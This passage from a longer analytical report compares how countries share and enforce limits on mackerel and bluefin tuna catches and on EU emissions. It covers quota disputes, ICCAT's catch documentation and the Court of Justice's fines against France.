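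The extra risk from exceeding the advice looks fairly small. ICES estimated that the stock had a 57 per cent chance of still being below the limit in 2027 if countries caught 299,010 tonnes, compared with 50 per cent under the advice and 39 per cent with no fishing. A government could reasonably decide to accept the additional seven percentage points of risk to protect jobs in its ports.

However, the estimate of 57 per cent assumes that all countries catch only 299,010 tonnes in total. The four parties allocated themselves 79.45 per cent of that, about 237,600 tonnes, which left 61,400 tonnes for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. Even without any catch by the EU or Greenland, the five quotas add up to about 305,100 tonnes. That is more than the four parties' TAC and 75 per cent above the scientific advice.

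The EU followed the advice. According to EUbusiness, its ministers initially set limits for the first half of 2026 at 90 per cent of the advised level, because the season comes early in the year. The European fishing industry was furious at the other four. In *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field*, the industry body Europêche argued that countries which had set themselves high quotas were now having those quotas recognised, and called on the EU to act against "institutionalised overfishing".

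Each of the four parties can exceed its quota by up to 10 per cent and have the excess deducted from the following year's quota, without the 30 per cent penalty that Kyoto imposed. Each can also carry over up to 10 per cent of its quota if it is unused. In the same document, the four asked ICES to test a long-term plan that would suspend both options whenever the stock was low, but they allowed both for 2026 although the stock was already low. They also asked ICES to test what would happen if catches were always 10, 20 or 30 per cent above its advice.

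By September 2026, Norway's Institute of Marine Research (Havforskningsinstituttet) expected the year's total catch to be about 400,000 tonnes (*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). That is about half of what countries caught in 2025, and the four-party deal may have contributed to the cut, but it is still more than twice what ICES advised.

### How large has the overshoot been?

ICES puts the average overshoot since 2010 at 39 per cent. The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group (NAPA), which represents companies that want sustainable supplies of these fish, put it at 33 per cent over the past decade, according to FiskerForum. Dividing each year's catch by the advice (or by the top of the range, where ICES gave one) reproduces both figures, with an average excess of 39 per cent for 2010 to 2024 and 33 per cent for 2015 to 2024. The second average is lower because it leaves out the first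 five years of the dispute, when catches were 39 to 73 per cent above the advice.

NAPA's other figure, an excess of more than a million tonnes in five years, also matches ICES's data for 2020 to 2024. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies sustainable fisheries, gives a much larger excess of 7.5 million tonnes over a decade, but that figure also covers herring and blue whiting (reported in the Russian trade press, in Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*). Mackerel accounted for about 2.5 million tonnes from 2015 to 2024, according to ICES's data.

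Estimates also differ depending on whether they count quotas or catches. In 2024 the countries' quotas added up to 34 per cent more than the advised catch, but their fleets did not use them all, and the actual catch was 21 per cent above the advised level.

The overfishing began before the dispute. From 1998 to 2007, before Iceland's catch rose sharply, the total catch exceeded the advice by an average of about 20 per cent. In some of those years, the agreed TAC was itself above the advice. In 1999, for example, it was 562,000 tonnes, against an advised 437,000. A full agreement on shares would remove one cause of overfishing, but governments could still set the total too high.

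Overfishing was only one reason for the 70 per cent cut in the 2026 advice. ICES had also seen low numbers of young fish since 2017 and had revised its method of assessing the stock.

### Attempts at pressure

The EU's main attempt to punish a coastal state concerned herring, another stock that moves between countries' waters. In 2013 the Faroes rejected their 5.16 per cent share of the herring catch and set themselves a quota of 105,230 tonnes, or 17 per cent of the total allowable catch. In August the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel that the Faroes had caught from the shared stocks, and closed its ports to vessels involved in the fishery. Denmark, an EU member that also represents the Faroes abroad, had to bring a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization on their behalf. The Faroes also started arbitration under the law of the sea.

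Neither case reached a ruling. In June 2014 the Faroes agreed to limit that year's herring catch to 40,000 tonnes, and the EU lifted its trade measures in August. The measures seem to have worked, in that the Faroes cut their quota by more than 60 per cent. But the advised total had also fallen, to 418,487 tonnes, so although the Faroes gave up much of their claim, they still ended up with 9.6 per cent of the total, nearly twice their old share.

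Some of the pressure has come from buyers. Many European supermarkets prefer fish with the blue label of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which suspended its certificates for North-East Atlantic mackerel in 2019. The herring and blue whiting fisheries later lost theirs too. Losing the label gives the whole industry a reason to want a deal, but it is a poor way of punishing a particular country, because a fleet that keeps to its fair share loses the label along with everyone else. That fleet cannot regain the label by fishing less if the others keep overfishing.

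In June 2026, NEAFC adopted measures against Russia alone, limiting it to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in international waters. This was half a per cent of the 2026 TAC and about 2 per cent of the quota Russia had set itself. Vessels that exceeded the limit would lose access to ports and services. Russia objected, but an objection releases a country from the rule without obliging other countries to unload its fish or refuel its ships. According to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), the EU, the UK and Iceland decided to apply the restrictions in their own jurisdictions, including by closing their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the permitted amount.

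This is probably a better way of dealing with an objector than a catch limit alone, because the other members can carry out the penalty without the objector's consent. The size of the limit is harder to defend as a fair share. Russia took 7 per cent of the catch in 2005, when Iceland took almost none, and 9 per cent in 2024. Zonal attachment would give Russia much less than past catches would, since it fishes mostly outside its own waters. The countries restricting Russia had themselves been catching more than scientists advised, though the EU decided to follow the advice for 2026. Fishnews' *НЕАФК обсудит стратегии на 2027 год* reported in November that Kirill Kolonchin, the head of the Russian delegation, had complained of persistent overfishing caused by rival claims and accused one party of using NEAFC for political pressure.

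At the November meeting, a majority extended the restrictions to 2027, with a limit of 1,765 tonnes, again half a per cent of the TAC, and penalties for exceeding it. Russia voted against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. It is too early to tell how much the measures have reduced Russia's catch.

The Faroes have continued to trade fishing rights with Russia. Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027 under new Russia* describes a deal that gives Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel for 2027, nearly three times the NEAFC limit, along with other fish. In return, Faroese boats can catch 7,300 tonnes of cod and smaller amounts of other species in Russian waters. If the mackerel comes out of the Faroese quota, the swap does not increase the total catch, but it eases the pressure on Russia. The Faroes still bar two Russian shipping companies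 from their ports and waters.

### The advice and the talks for 2027

ICES advised a maximum catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reported this as an increase of 102 per cent, while *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported a cut of 11 per cent. Both can be right, because it is about twice the 2026 advice but some 11 or 12 per cent less than countries were expected to catch in 2026.

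The advice rose so sharply because the estimated spawning stock had reached 3.2 million tonnes, just above the critical limit. ICES is much more cautious when the stock is below the limit, so a small change in the estimate near that point can change the advice a lot. Havforskningsinstituttet attributes the increase in the stock to the large cut in catches and a reasonable number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock. It also warns that even if countries follow the advice, the stock has a 33 per cent chance of falling below the limit in 2028.

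The decision on the 2026 TAC can hardly have caused the improvement, although Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish mackerel industry group, told Strong that the improvement "vindicates" it. ICES had earlier forecast a spawning stock of 2.75 million tonnes in 2026 if countries followed its advice, 2.71 million if they caught 435,390 tonnes, and only 2.78 million if they stopped fishing completely. The later estimate was more than 400,000 tonnes higher than any of these, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the choice of TAC, such as more young fish or a revised view of the stock.

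All six coastal states met in London on 20–22 October 2026 and agreed to the advised total of 352,938 tonnes, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. This improved on the previous year, when the four parties and the EU had worked from different totals. But the six states did not agree on shares, and promised to resume talks as soon as possible.

In October 2024 the six parties agreed on a total catch of 576,958 tonnes for 2025, again without agreeing how to divide it, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. National quotas for 2025, including Russia's, added up to 760,714 tonnes, 32 per cent more than the agreed total.

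The four-party deal could reduce the excess. The four parties estimate that it limits the coastal states' combined catch to about 107.5 per cent of the TAC, down from almost 118 per cent, World Fishing reported. In 2027, that would still mean a catch of about 379,000 tonnes, some 26,000 above the advice, not counting Russia's catch. The deal runs through 2028, after which any of the four can leave with a year's notice. If they keep their shares, they will have about 280,400 tonnes in 2027, leaving 72,500 tonnes of the advised catch for the EU, Greenland and Russia.

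## Atlantic bluefin tuna: from ignored quotas to recovery

By the end of the 1990s, the countries that fish for Atlantic bluefin tuna had agreed on both a total catch and national shares, which the mackerel countries still haven't done. For about ten years, their fleets still caught far more than the agreed total. Catches in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean then fell by more than four fifths between 2007 and 2011, and the stock has grown strongly since.

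### How ICCAT sets and divides the quota

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) is the regional fisheries management organisation for tuna in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. It has more than 50 members, counting the EU as one, and manages bluefin as two stocks, divided at 45 degrees west. The eastern stock spawns mainly in the Mediterranean and provides more than 90% of the catch.

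ICCAT's scientific committee advises on the TAC, and the members set it at their annual meeting in November, usually by consensus. The decision binds every member that doesn't object to it. Türkiye, for example, objected to its share of the eastern quota in the 2010s and set itself a larger one.

The original shares were based mainly on what each country's fleet had caught in the early 1990s. Developing coastal states have since bargained for more. For 2026, Norway has about 0.95 per cent of the eastern total allowable catch of 48,403 tonnes, or 461 tonnes, according to Baird Maritime's *Norway increases Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing quota for 2026*. It could add about 74 tonnes left over from earlier quotas, and its government divided the total of 535 tonnes among fishing boats, research and accidental catches.

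Since 2022 members have had a formula, called a management procedure, to guide them in setting the TAC. It converts five measures of abundance in each area into catch limits that normally last three years. Scientists tested it on simulated stocks and expect it to give a 60 per cent chance that both stocks stay healthy over the next 30 years.

### Catching twice the limit

In 2006 ICCAT's scientists advised cutting the eastern catch to about 15,000 tonnes. Members set a total allowable catch (TAC) of 29,500 tonnes for 2007. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, a 2025 scientific summary, estimates that year's catch at about 61,000 tonnes, about twice the TAC and four times what the scientists had advised.

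Governments had reported only about 32,800 tonnes of this, already over the limit, and the scientists estimated the other 28,200 tonnes. ICCAT's *BFT*, the previous year's summary, explains that they based such estimates on the number of vessels working in the Mediterranean and their usual catch rates. The scientists concluded that governments had seriously under-reported catches from the mid-1990s to 2007.

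Tuna farming made under-reporting easier. Most of the catch came from purse seiners, boats that close a large net around a school of fish. Instead of landing the tuna, many crews transferred them live into floating cages, which tugs towed to coastal farms. The farms fattened the fish for several months before selling them. Nobody weighed the tuna when they were caught, and even an honest crew would have difficulty counting several hundred large fish swimming underwater.

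ICCAT already had a rule for repaying overcatch. Under a 1996 decision, a country that exceeded its quota had to repay the excess from a later quota, and a repeat offender could have its quota cut by at least 125 per cent of the excess. The penalty resembled Kyoto's 1.3 rule, but ICCAT couldn't deduct catches that no government had recorded.

In 2008 three independent experts reviewed ICCAT's performance at its request. They wrote that members' management of bluefin was "widely regarded as an international disgrace", as quoted in ENN's *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review*. According to Greenpeace, the experts called for a suspension of bluefin fishing in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean until countries fully complied with ICCAT's rules. Members refused, and that November they set a total allowable catch of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, although their scientists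 had advised between 8,500 and 15,000.

### Lower quotas and tighter controls

The TAC fell by more than half between 2007 and 2011, and reported catches fell even further. The catches in the table add ICCAT's figures for the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean, in tonnes:

| Year | TAC | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29,500 | 61,001 (estimated) |
| 2008 | 28,500 | 24,463 |
| 2009 | 22,000 | 19,820 |
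| 2010 | 13,500 | 11,340 |
| 2011 | 12,900 | 9,775 |
| 2012 | 12,900 | 10,935 |
| 2024 | 40,570 | 39,427 |

The drop from 2007 to 2008 is probably exaggerated, because the scientists stopped adding an estimate for unreported fish after 2007. The Pew Environment Group, which campaigned for lower quotas, calculated from trade records that more than twice the 2010 quota was sold that year. Such calculations are uncertain, since farmed tuna gain weight and traders can keep frozen fish for years, but they are a reason to be cautious about the early figures.

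ICCAT also made members shrink their fleets. Each had to compare what its boats could catch with its quota, then remove at least a quarter of the excess capacity by 2010 and all of it by 2013. For example, a country with a quota of 1,000 tonnes and 40 boats that could each catch 50 tonnes a year would have to withdraw 20 of them or stop them from fishing for bluefin. Smaller fleets also reduced the temptation to cheat, because an owner who can cover a boat's costs with its legal quota has less need of an illegal catch.

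Members must now submit a fishing plan every year for the others to question and approve. At the meeting on the 2026 plans, Albania assigned almost all of its 457 tonnes to two purse seiners and answered written questions from the EU about its tuna farm (ICCAT, 2026).

ICCAT placed observers from a regional programme on large purse seiners and at farms, and later on every purse seiner. It also shortened the purse-seine season, where even a few weeks can make a large difference to the catch because the boats fish while the tuna gather to spawn. The purse-seine catch in the Mediterranean fell from an estimated 48,994 tonnes in 2007 to 4,293 tonnes in 2011.

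Once governments recorded catches more reliably, the repayment rule began to matter. The EU had exceeded its 2007 quota, largely because of French boats, so it gave up about 1,500 tonnes, roughly a fifth, of its 2011 quota. That left it with about 5,760 tonnes, and ICCAT's table shows that the countries then in the EU caught about 5,660. Unlike Canada under Kyoto, the EU made up for its excess catch, but it also had more to lose by leaving, because a country outside ICCAT would have trouble selling its tuna.

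### Documents that follow the fish

ICCAT's catch documentation programme started in 2008. For a farmed tuna it works roughly like this:

1. The captain records the catch on a numbered document. The boat's government may validate it only if the fish fit within the national quota.
2. The document follows the fish from the net to the towing cage and on to the farm, with a record of each transfer.
3. Cameras film the fish as they enter the farm. Since 2014, paired cameras have allowed inspectors to estimate each fish's length, and from that its weight. If the boat documented 100 tonnes and the film shows 120, the farm has to release 20.
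4. When the farm kills the fish, it records their number and weight. A buyer in another country may import them only with a valid document.

An electronic system later replaced most of the paper, which made it harder to use one document for two batches of fish.

The programme could have such an effect because Japan bought most of the catch, around four fifths by most estimates. Large bluefin are worth much more as sashimi in Japan than almost anywhere else. If a 200-kilogram tuna sells for 15 euros a kilogram with a valid document and half that without one, the document is worth 1,500 euros to the seller, far more than it costs to complete. The same weight of mackerel might sell for 300 euros, and buyers in dozens of countries would accept it.

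Japan also had its own reasons to turn away undocumented fish. Its bluefin fleet competed with the cheats, and its traders stood to lose their supply if the stock collapsed or other countries banned the trade. Border checks could therefore help enforce ICCAT's rules, which ICCAT had no power to do itself, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban does for ozone-depleting substances. Japan's own catches are also fairly easy to check. Its 2025 plan, recorded by ICCAT, limited its 42 bluefin boats to ten Japanese ports.

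ICCAT had used access to this market as leverage before. In 1996 it told members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose flags some vessel owners used to avoid the quotas. All three countries later joined ICCAT. But an import ban on non-members did not stop members from breaking the rules, and members did most of the overfishing in the 2000s.

ICCAT has done worse with other species. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016) reports that a second independent review found better management, particularly of eastern bluefin, but raised a new concern about bigeye tuna. In November 2026 ICCAT's Compliance Committee found widespread failures to report shark catches, according to Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules, maintains shortfin mako retention* (2026). This suggests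 that the controls on bluefin fishing and the market for bluefin contributed a good deal to its recovery, since ICCAT's membership and voting rules are the same for all these fish.

### The proposal to ban international trade

In 2009 Monaco proposed listing Atlantic bluefin under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), a treaty that restricts trade in threatened animals and plants. The listing would have ended commercial trade between countries, though the EU could still have sold its catch at home. Japan said it would use its right to opt out, but its suppliers would also have had to opt out to keep selling to it. They included the EU, which had more than half of the quota.

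ICCAT met in Recife, Brazil, a few months before the vote. Members could not agree on a complete fishing ban, but they cut the 2010 TAC from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500 and shortened the purse-seine season by a month (RTTNews, *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue-fin Tuna Fishing Quota*). In March 2010, CITES members voted the proposal down 68 to 20, with 30 abstentions.

The threat of a listing probably made the cut deeper. ICCAT's members had ignored similar scientific advice for years, and a large cut strengthened their argument that ICCAT could manage the fishery without CITES. But the threat doesn't explain everything. The review had embarrassed members, the documentation programme was already running, and the European Commission had begun closing its own purse-seine fishery early. Members also kept the TAC below 13,500 tonnes until 2015, long after the vote, although Monaco or another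 country could have proposed a listing again.

### The recovery and the current quota

The newest full assessment of the eastern stock, from 2022, uses data up to 2020. All three of its models show a strong increase in the total weight of spawning fish since the late 2000s, but their estimates of the increase differ.

The models also differ on whether countries were fishing too hard. They put the fishing rate at 1.16, 0.72 and 0.54 times the scientists' target, where anything above 1 means overfishing. The scientists combined these results into an estimate of 0.81, which means no overfishing, but the 95 per cent range runs from 0.48 to 1.62. They did not estimate whether the stock had reached its ideal size, because they were too unsure how many young fish to expect. In July 2026 they were working on an update but, according to ICCAT (2026), lacked data on the size of fish in Spain's catches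 for 2022 to 2024.

In November 2025 members raised the eastern TAC by 19.3 per cent to 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028, as ICCAT (2025) announced. The November 2026 meeting in Vilamoura, Portugal, left it unchanged, according to Europa Press' *La Xunta destaca que los acuerdos del ICCAT dan "estabilidad" a la*. The new TAC is 64 per cent higher than the 2007 limit, but well below what fleets caught that year.

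Countries' shares were easier to change because the total allowable catch was growing. The EU's quota rose from 21,503 to 25,164 tonnes, according to Agence Europe's *ICCAT increases bluefin tuna catch quotas for EU fleet by 16%* (2025), while its share of the total fell from 53 to 52 per cent. At its old share, it would have received about 490 tonnes more. Europêche's *ICCAT* lists Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal as new entrants. Mackerel negotiators, by contrast, have had to fit newcomers into a shrinking total.

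Members did not follow the formula strictly, though. A new genetic study had suggested that the western stock was larger than previously thought, so scientists offered two pairs of limits. The original formula gave 48,403 tonnes in the east and 2,568 in the west, while a version adjusted for the new evidence gave 45,191 and 2,963. Members chose the higher eastern figure and set the western limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, which is above both western figures and exactly 120 per cent of the original one. ICCAT (2025) justified this by citing a rule that catches of up to 120 per cent don't count as exceptional.

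The western catch had already exceeded its limit in 2024, at 2,961 tonnes against 2,726, although carried-over quota may have allowed some of the excess. In 2026 the United States said it would count only commercial catches against its western quota and report recreational catches separately. The EU disagreed with this reading of the rules in a letter to ICCAT (ICCAT, 2026). If other members also excluded recreational catches, the total catch could exceed the TAC without any member officially exceeding its quota.

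### How much did enforcement contribute?

Between 2007 and 2011 the eastern catch fell by about 51,200 tonnes. If fleets had kept to the 2007 TAC, it would have fallen by 31,500 tonnes, about three fifths of the actual decline. The lower TAC would then account for another 16,600 tonnes, and the remaining 3,100 came from fleets catching less than the TAC allowed.

But this calculation counts the effect of enforcement first. If ICCAT had lowered the TAC to 12,900 tonnes and fleets had continued to catch about twice the limit, they would have taken about 26,700 tonnes, a fall of 34,300, and most of the reduction would seem to come from the lower quota. The two measures worked together, because better enforcement of the 2007 TAC would still have left catches at nearly twice the recommended level, and many fleets would have ignored a lower TAC without enforcement.

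Natural factors also helped the stock recover. ICCAT's models show more young fish entering the stock after 1990 than before, and scientists identified an especially large group born in 2003. These fish reached spawning age around 2008, just as catches were falling. Without them, the recovery would probably have been slower.

The stock probably recovered because young fish were plentiful and lower catches finally let enough of them grow up. Young fish had been more numerous since about 1990, but this can't explain the recovery alone, because the spawning stock kept declining until ICCAT's recovery plan of 2006, when the estimated fishing rate began to drop sharply. The plan also raised the minimum size in most fisheries to 30 kilograms, which protected most tuna until they were about four years old. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much each cause contributed, partly because the catches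 before 2008 are estimates.

### Illegal trade continues

In 2018 Europol and Spain's Civil Guard announced they had broken up a network selling illegal bluefin in Spain. They estimated that it handled about 2,500 tonnes a year, nearly 9 per cent of that year's eastern TAC, and made profits of 12.5 million euros. Much of the fish came from Italian and Maltese waters. The network sold to European buyers, so it avoided the checks at Japan's border. Investigators suspected that farms had used documents from legal catches to disguise illegal ones.

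Fattening tuna creates an opportunity for this kind of fraud. Suppose a farm takes in 100 tonnes of documented fish, which grow to 130 tonnes. If the farm claims they grew to 150, it can sell 20 tonnes of undocumented tuna under the same papers. To detect this, inspectors need good records of the fish's size on arrival and a realistic estimate of how fast they grow.

According to ICCAT's 2024 summary, illegal catches continue and scientists can't quantify them, which makes it harder to work out how much fishing the stock can support. Reported catches closely match the TAC, which shows that governments kept their official catches within the limit, but not that every fleet did. In November 2025, members adopted a rule on following up the findings of international inspections. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 4.3.2026 amending Regulation (EU) 2023/2053*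 (2026) put this rule into EU law and changed the requirements for video recording and observers' duties. In November 2026, members agreed to further improve bluefin controls, according to Europa Press' *España mejora opciones de Pesca en el Atlántico con alzas de capturas*.

Because bluefin have recovered, boats fishing for other species now catch them by accident more often. Masa's *Bluefin tuna quota* reports that in August 2026 Spain set aside 233 tonnes for such catches, up from 11.5 tonnes in earlier years, usually with a limit of one fish per trip. This gives crews a legal way to land fish they might otherwise throw back dead or sell without papers. Small-boat fishermen in Conil, near the Strait of Gibraltar, complained that a limit of one made no sense in waters full of tuna.

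## The European Union: national shares that a court can enforce

The EU's 27 member states divide emission cuts and fish among themselves much as the countries in the earlier cases did, but they have also given common institutions power over their governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a government to the Court of Justice, which can fine it. A government can't refuse to be judged, because its country accepted the Court's jurisdiction when it joined the EU.

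Members have also agreed to be bound by laws they vote against. Most climate and fisheries laws need the support of only 55 per cent of governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Japan could decline a second target under Kyoto, but an EU country that dislikes its share has to accept it, persuade the others to change it or leave the EU.

### How the EU divides its emission cuts

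The Effort Sharing Regulation covers emissions from road transport, buildings, farming, small industry and waste. Power stations and large factories belong to a separate carbon market, in which companies hold the allowances. The goal is to cut emissions covered by the regulation to 40 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. Each country has its own target, from a 10 per cent cut for Bulgaria to 50 per cent for Germany, Sweden and three others.

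The targets depend mainly on GDP per head, which is a version of ability to pay. The EU then adjusted them for some richer countries where cuts would be unusually expensive. In 2016 the Commission calculated that Ireland's income would justify a cut of 39 per cent, but it proposed 30 per cent. Ireland's target rose to 42 per cent in 2023, when the EU tightened the whole regulation. The earlier law, for 2013 to 2020, required no country to cut by more than 20 per cent and let the poorest increase their emissions by up to 20 per cent (European Union, 2009).

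The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/842* (2018) sets an annual emissions limit for each country. The first limits followed a straight line from the country's average emissions in 2016 to 2018 down to its 2030 target, so they depended on recent emissions as well as the target, which was based largely on income.

A country that emits less than its limit can save part of the difference or sell it to another member. A country that emits more can buy from others or borrow a limited amount from its own allocation for the next year. If it is still over its limit, the Commission multiplies the excess by 1.08 and adds the result to the country's emissions for the following year. The country also cannot sell any of its allocation until it complies.

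### A shortfall worked through

Suppose a country's limit falls from 40 million tonnes in 2026 to 36 million in 2030. Its emissions fall only half as fast, from 41 to 39 million, and it buys nothing. All quantities are in millions of tonnes:

| Year | Limit | Emissions | New excess | Carried over, with 8% added | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 41.0 | 1.0 | – | 1.00 |
| 2027 | 39 | 40.5 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 2.58 |
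| 2028 | 38 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 2.79 | 4.79 |
| 2029 | 37 | 39.5 | 2.5 | 5.17 | 7.67 |
| 2030 | 36 | 39.0 | 3.0 | 8.28 | 11.28 |

The country emitted 10 million tonnes too much over the five years but must make up 11.28 million. The 8 per cent charge compounds to 47 per cent over five years, which is steeper than the 30 per cent added by Kyoto's 1.3 rule. The penalty is still not severe, and it stops working in 2030 because the regulation sets no limits for later years from which the excess could be deducted.

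After that, the Commission would have to rely on infringement proceedings, which it can bring for almost any breach of EU law:

1. It sends the government a letter of formal notice, usually with two months to reply.
2. If the reply doesn't satisfy it, it issues a "reasoned opinion" that sets out the breach and a deadline for ending it.
3. If the breach continues, it can take the case to the Court of Justice, which rules on whether the country has broken the law.
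4. If the country ignores the ruling, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a fine.

The Commission often takes the first step. The Brussels Times' *EU begins legal steps against 20 countries over delayed energy reporting* describes letters to Austria and Romania over incomplete reports on their energy and climate plans. By contrast, countries that missed the 2025 deadline for new Paris pledges faced no penalty.

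### Which countries are likely to miss

In November 2026 the Commission identified nine countries that were not making enough progress, as Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus not on course to meet 2030 climate targets* (2026) reports. It expects three of them to exceed their limits for 2021 to 2025 and eight to exceed those for 2026 to 2030:

| Country | Cut required by 2030 | Over its limits, 2021–2025 | Over its limits, 2026–2030 |
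|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 48% | | Yes |
| Croatia | 16.7% | Yes | |
| Cyprus | 32% | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | 50% | | Yes |
| Ireland | 42% | | Yes |
| Italy | 43.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Lithuania | 21% | | Yes |
| Malta | 19% | | Yes |
| Sweden | 50% | | Yes |

Demanding targets don't explain all of these failures. Denmark and Finland also have to cut by 50 per cent and are not on the list. Malta has one of the easiest targets but one of the largest projected gaps.

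The nine governments will each have three months to submit a corrective plan. The Commission will check the first period in 2027 and the second in 2032. According to the news site To Thema Online, Commission spokesperson Anna-Kaisa Itkonen told journalists that the Commission could open infringement proceedings, but that this was neither the first step nor the priority.

The European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* projects that the emissions covered by the regulation will be 38.5 per cent below 2005 levels in 2030, close to the target of 40 per cent. That may be optimistic, since these emissions hardly changed in 2025. To reach the EU's overall climate target, they would have to fall as much in five years as in the previous two decades, according to European Environment Agency figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU emissions cuts stall despite nearing 2030 target,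 warns new report*.

### What buying allocations could cost

The Commission expects other members to have about 140 million tonnes to spare, enough to cover the nine countries' shortfalls. They could have this surplus even if the EU misses its 2030 target, because countries can save unused allocations from earlier years. But no government has yet reported a sale for this period, so nobody knows the price.

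Campaigners at Transport & Environment estimated that Germany would have to pay 16.2 billion euros and Italy 15.5 billion, assuming a price of 129 euros a tonne (Frost 2024, *Italy, Germany, France*). That forecast looks too high, because the two countries would have to buy about 246 million tonnes, far more than the surplus that the Commission now thinks would cover all nine countries. At the same price, the whole surplus would cost 18 billion euros, and the country in the worked example would pay 1.46 billion to clear its debt, or 564 million at 50 euros a tonne.

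Ireland's fiscal watchdog put the cost of missing the country's 2030 targets at 6.8 to 26 billion euros, payable in 2032, according to The Irish Times' *Missing climate targets could cost Ireland €13bn annually by 2050* (2026). That is roughly 2 to 8 per cent of a year's national income. A later article, *Missing emissions reduction targets could cost Ireland €9.6bn by 2032* (Ní Aodha, 2026), gives a figure near the bottom of that range. A government that buys allocations is paying another government for them, though The Irish Times calls the payments fines. Cunningham (2026), in *How much will shortfalls in EU climate targets cost Ireland?*, also includes possible costs from missing renewable energy and land-use targets, which are separate from effort sharing.

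All member states met their limits for 2013 to 2020, but those limits were looser than the current ones, and the pandemic lowered emissions in the final year. Germany covered its excess emissions by buying about 11 million tonnes of allocations from Bulgaria, Czechia and Hungary. If several large countries need to buy allocations at once in 2032, sellers will be able to charge much more.

### Fixed shares of fish

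EU fisheries ministers set most catch limits each December, after the Commission proposes them. They don't have to argue about shares every year, because each country gets a fixed percentage of the limit for each stock. A country with a 30 per cent share gets 3,000 tonnes when the limit is 10,000 tonnes, and 1,800 tonnes if the limit falls to 6,000.

The EU calls this principle relative stability. Governments agreed on the percentages in 1983, based mainly on catches in the 1970s. They gave some extra fish to regions that depended heavily on fishing and to fleets that had lost access to distant waters. Countries can swap quotas, but the percentages have hardly changed. Because some fish have moved, a country can have little quota for fish that are now common off its coast. The advantage of relative stability is that a country cannot increase its share by overfishing, as the newcomers to the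 mackerel fishery probably did.

If a country exceeds its quota, the Commission can deduct the excess from a later quota without going to court. Under the EU's 2009 control regulation, the deduction grows with the size of the breach:

| Catch above quota | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 1.0 |
| 5–10% | 1.1 |
| 10–20% | 1.2 |
| 20–40% | 1.4 |
| 40–50% | 1.8 |
| Over 50% | 2.0 |

A country that catches 1,150 tonnes against a quota of 1,000 loses 150 × 1.2 = 180 tonnes of quota. If it has overfished repeatedly, the Commission multiplies the deduction by a further 1.5, to 270 tonnes. For an excess of 100 tonnes or less, the Commission deducts only the excess.

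Spain exceeded its 2010 mackerel quota by about 19,600 tonnes. The Commission ordered it to give up twice that amount of quota over the following years. No institution could make a similar deduction from Iceland or the Faroes.

### The case against France

A quota deduction works only if the government counts its catches honestly and polices its ports. In 2005, the Court ruled against France in Case C-304/02 for failing to do that policing. French authorities had let fishermen sell fish below the legal minimum size, which EU law sets so that young fish can grow and breed.

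The Court first ruled against France in June 1991, over inadequate controls between 1984 and 1987. The Commission's inspectors kept returning to French ports, and on each of six visits described by the Court of Justice (2005), they found undersized fish, including small hake on sale under a code that broke EU marketing rules. On five of those visits, no official with the power to act was monitoring the landings and sales; on the sixth, such officials were present but did nothing. Of the 73 size offences that France reported for 2001, only eight led to a fine.

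The Commission went back to the Court in 2002 and asked for a penalty of 316,500 euros a day. France replied that it had increased its inspections, but its own statistics showed fewer in 2003 than in 2002. The judges noted that when a member fails to control its fleet, it harms the other members and their fishing industries. They also rejected 13 governments' argument that the treaty allowed a lump sum or a recurring penalty, but not both.

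In July 2005 the Court ordered France to pay 20 million euros at once and 57,761,250 euros for every six months that the breach continued, equivalent to the daily rate the Commission had requested. No member state had previously had to pay both a lump sum and a recurring penalty, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes Court ruling on continued failure by France* (2005). The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested a lump sum of 115.5 million euros, according to a Court of Justice press release.

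France paid the lump sum and one six-month penalty before the Commission accepted in 2006 that French controls were adequate. France had not met that standard in the 14 years after the first ruling, so the penalties probably mattered. But inspectors had already seen some improvement in Brittany in 2003, when France faced only the threat of a fine.

### What the Court cannot fix

The French case took 21 years from the first offences to the fine. Enforcing the emissions rules may not be much faster, since the Commission will wait until 2027 to check emissions from 2021, and any lawsuit would start after that. By then, the ministers who made the decisions may have left office.

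The Court can enforce catch limits on countries, but it does little to make those limits strict. ICES recommended no catch at all of western Baltic herring for 2019, and EU ministers allowed 9,001 tonnes. They allowed 3,150 tonnes the next year and 1,575 the year after, although the advice was still zero. In 2024 the Court upheld several other limits that ministers had set above zero although ICES had advised zero. Ministers had argued that banning even accidental catches of these fish would close fisheries for healthy stocks.

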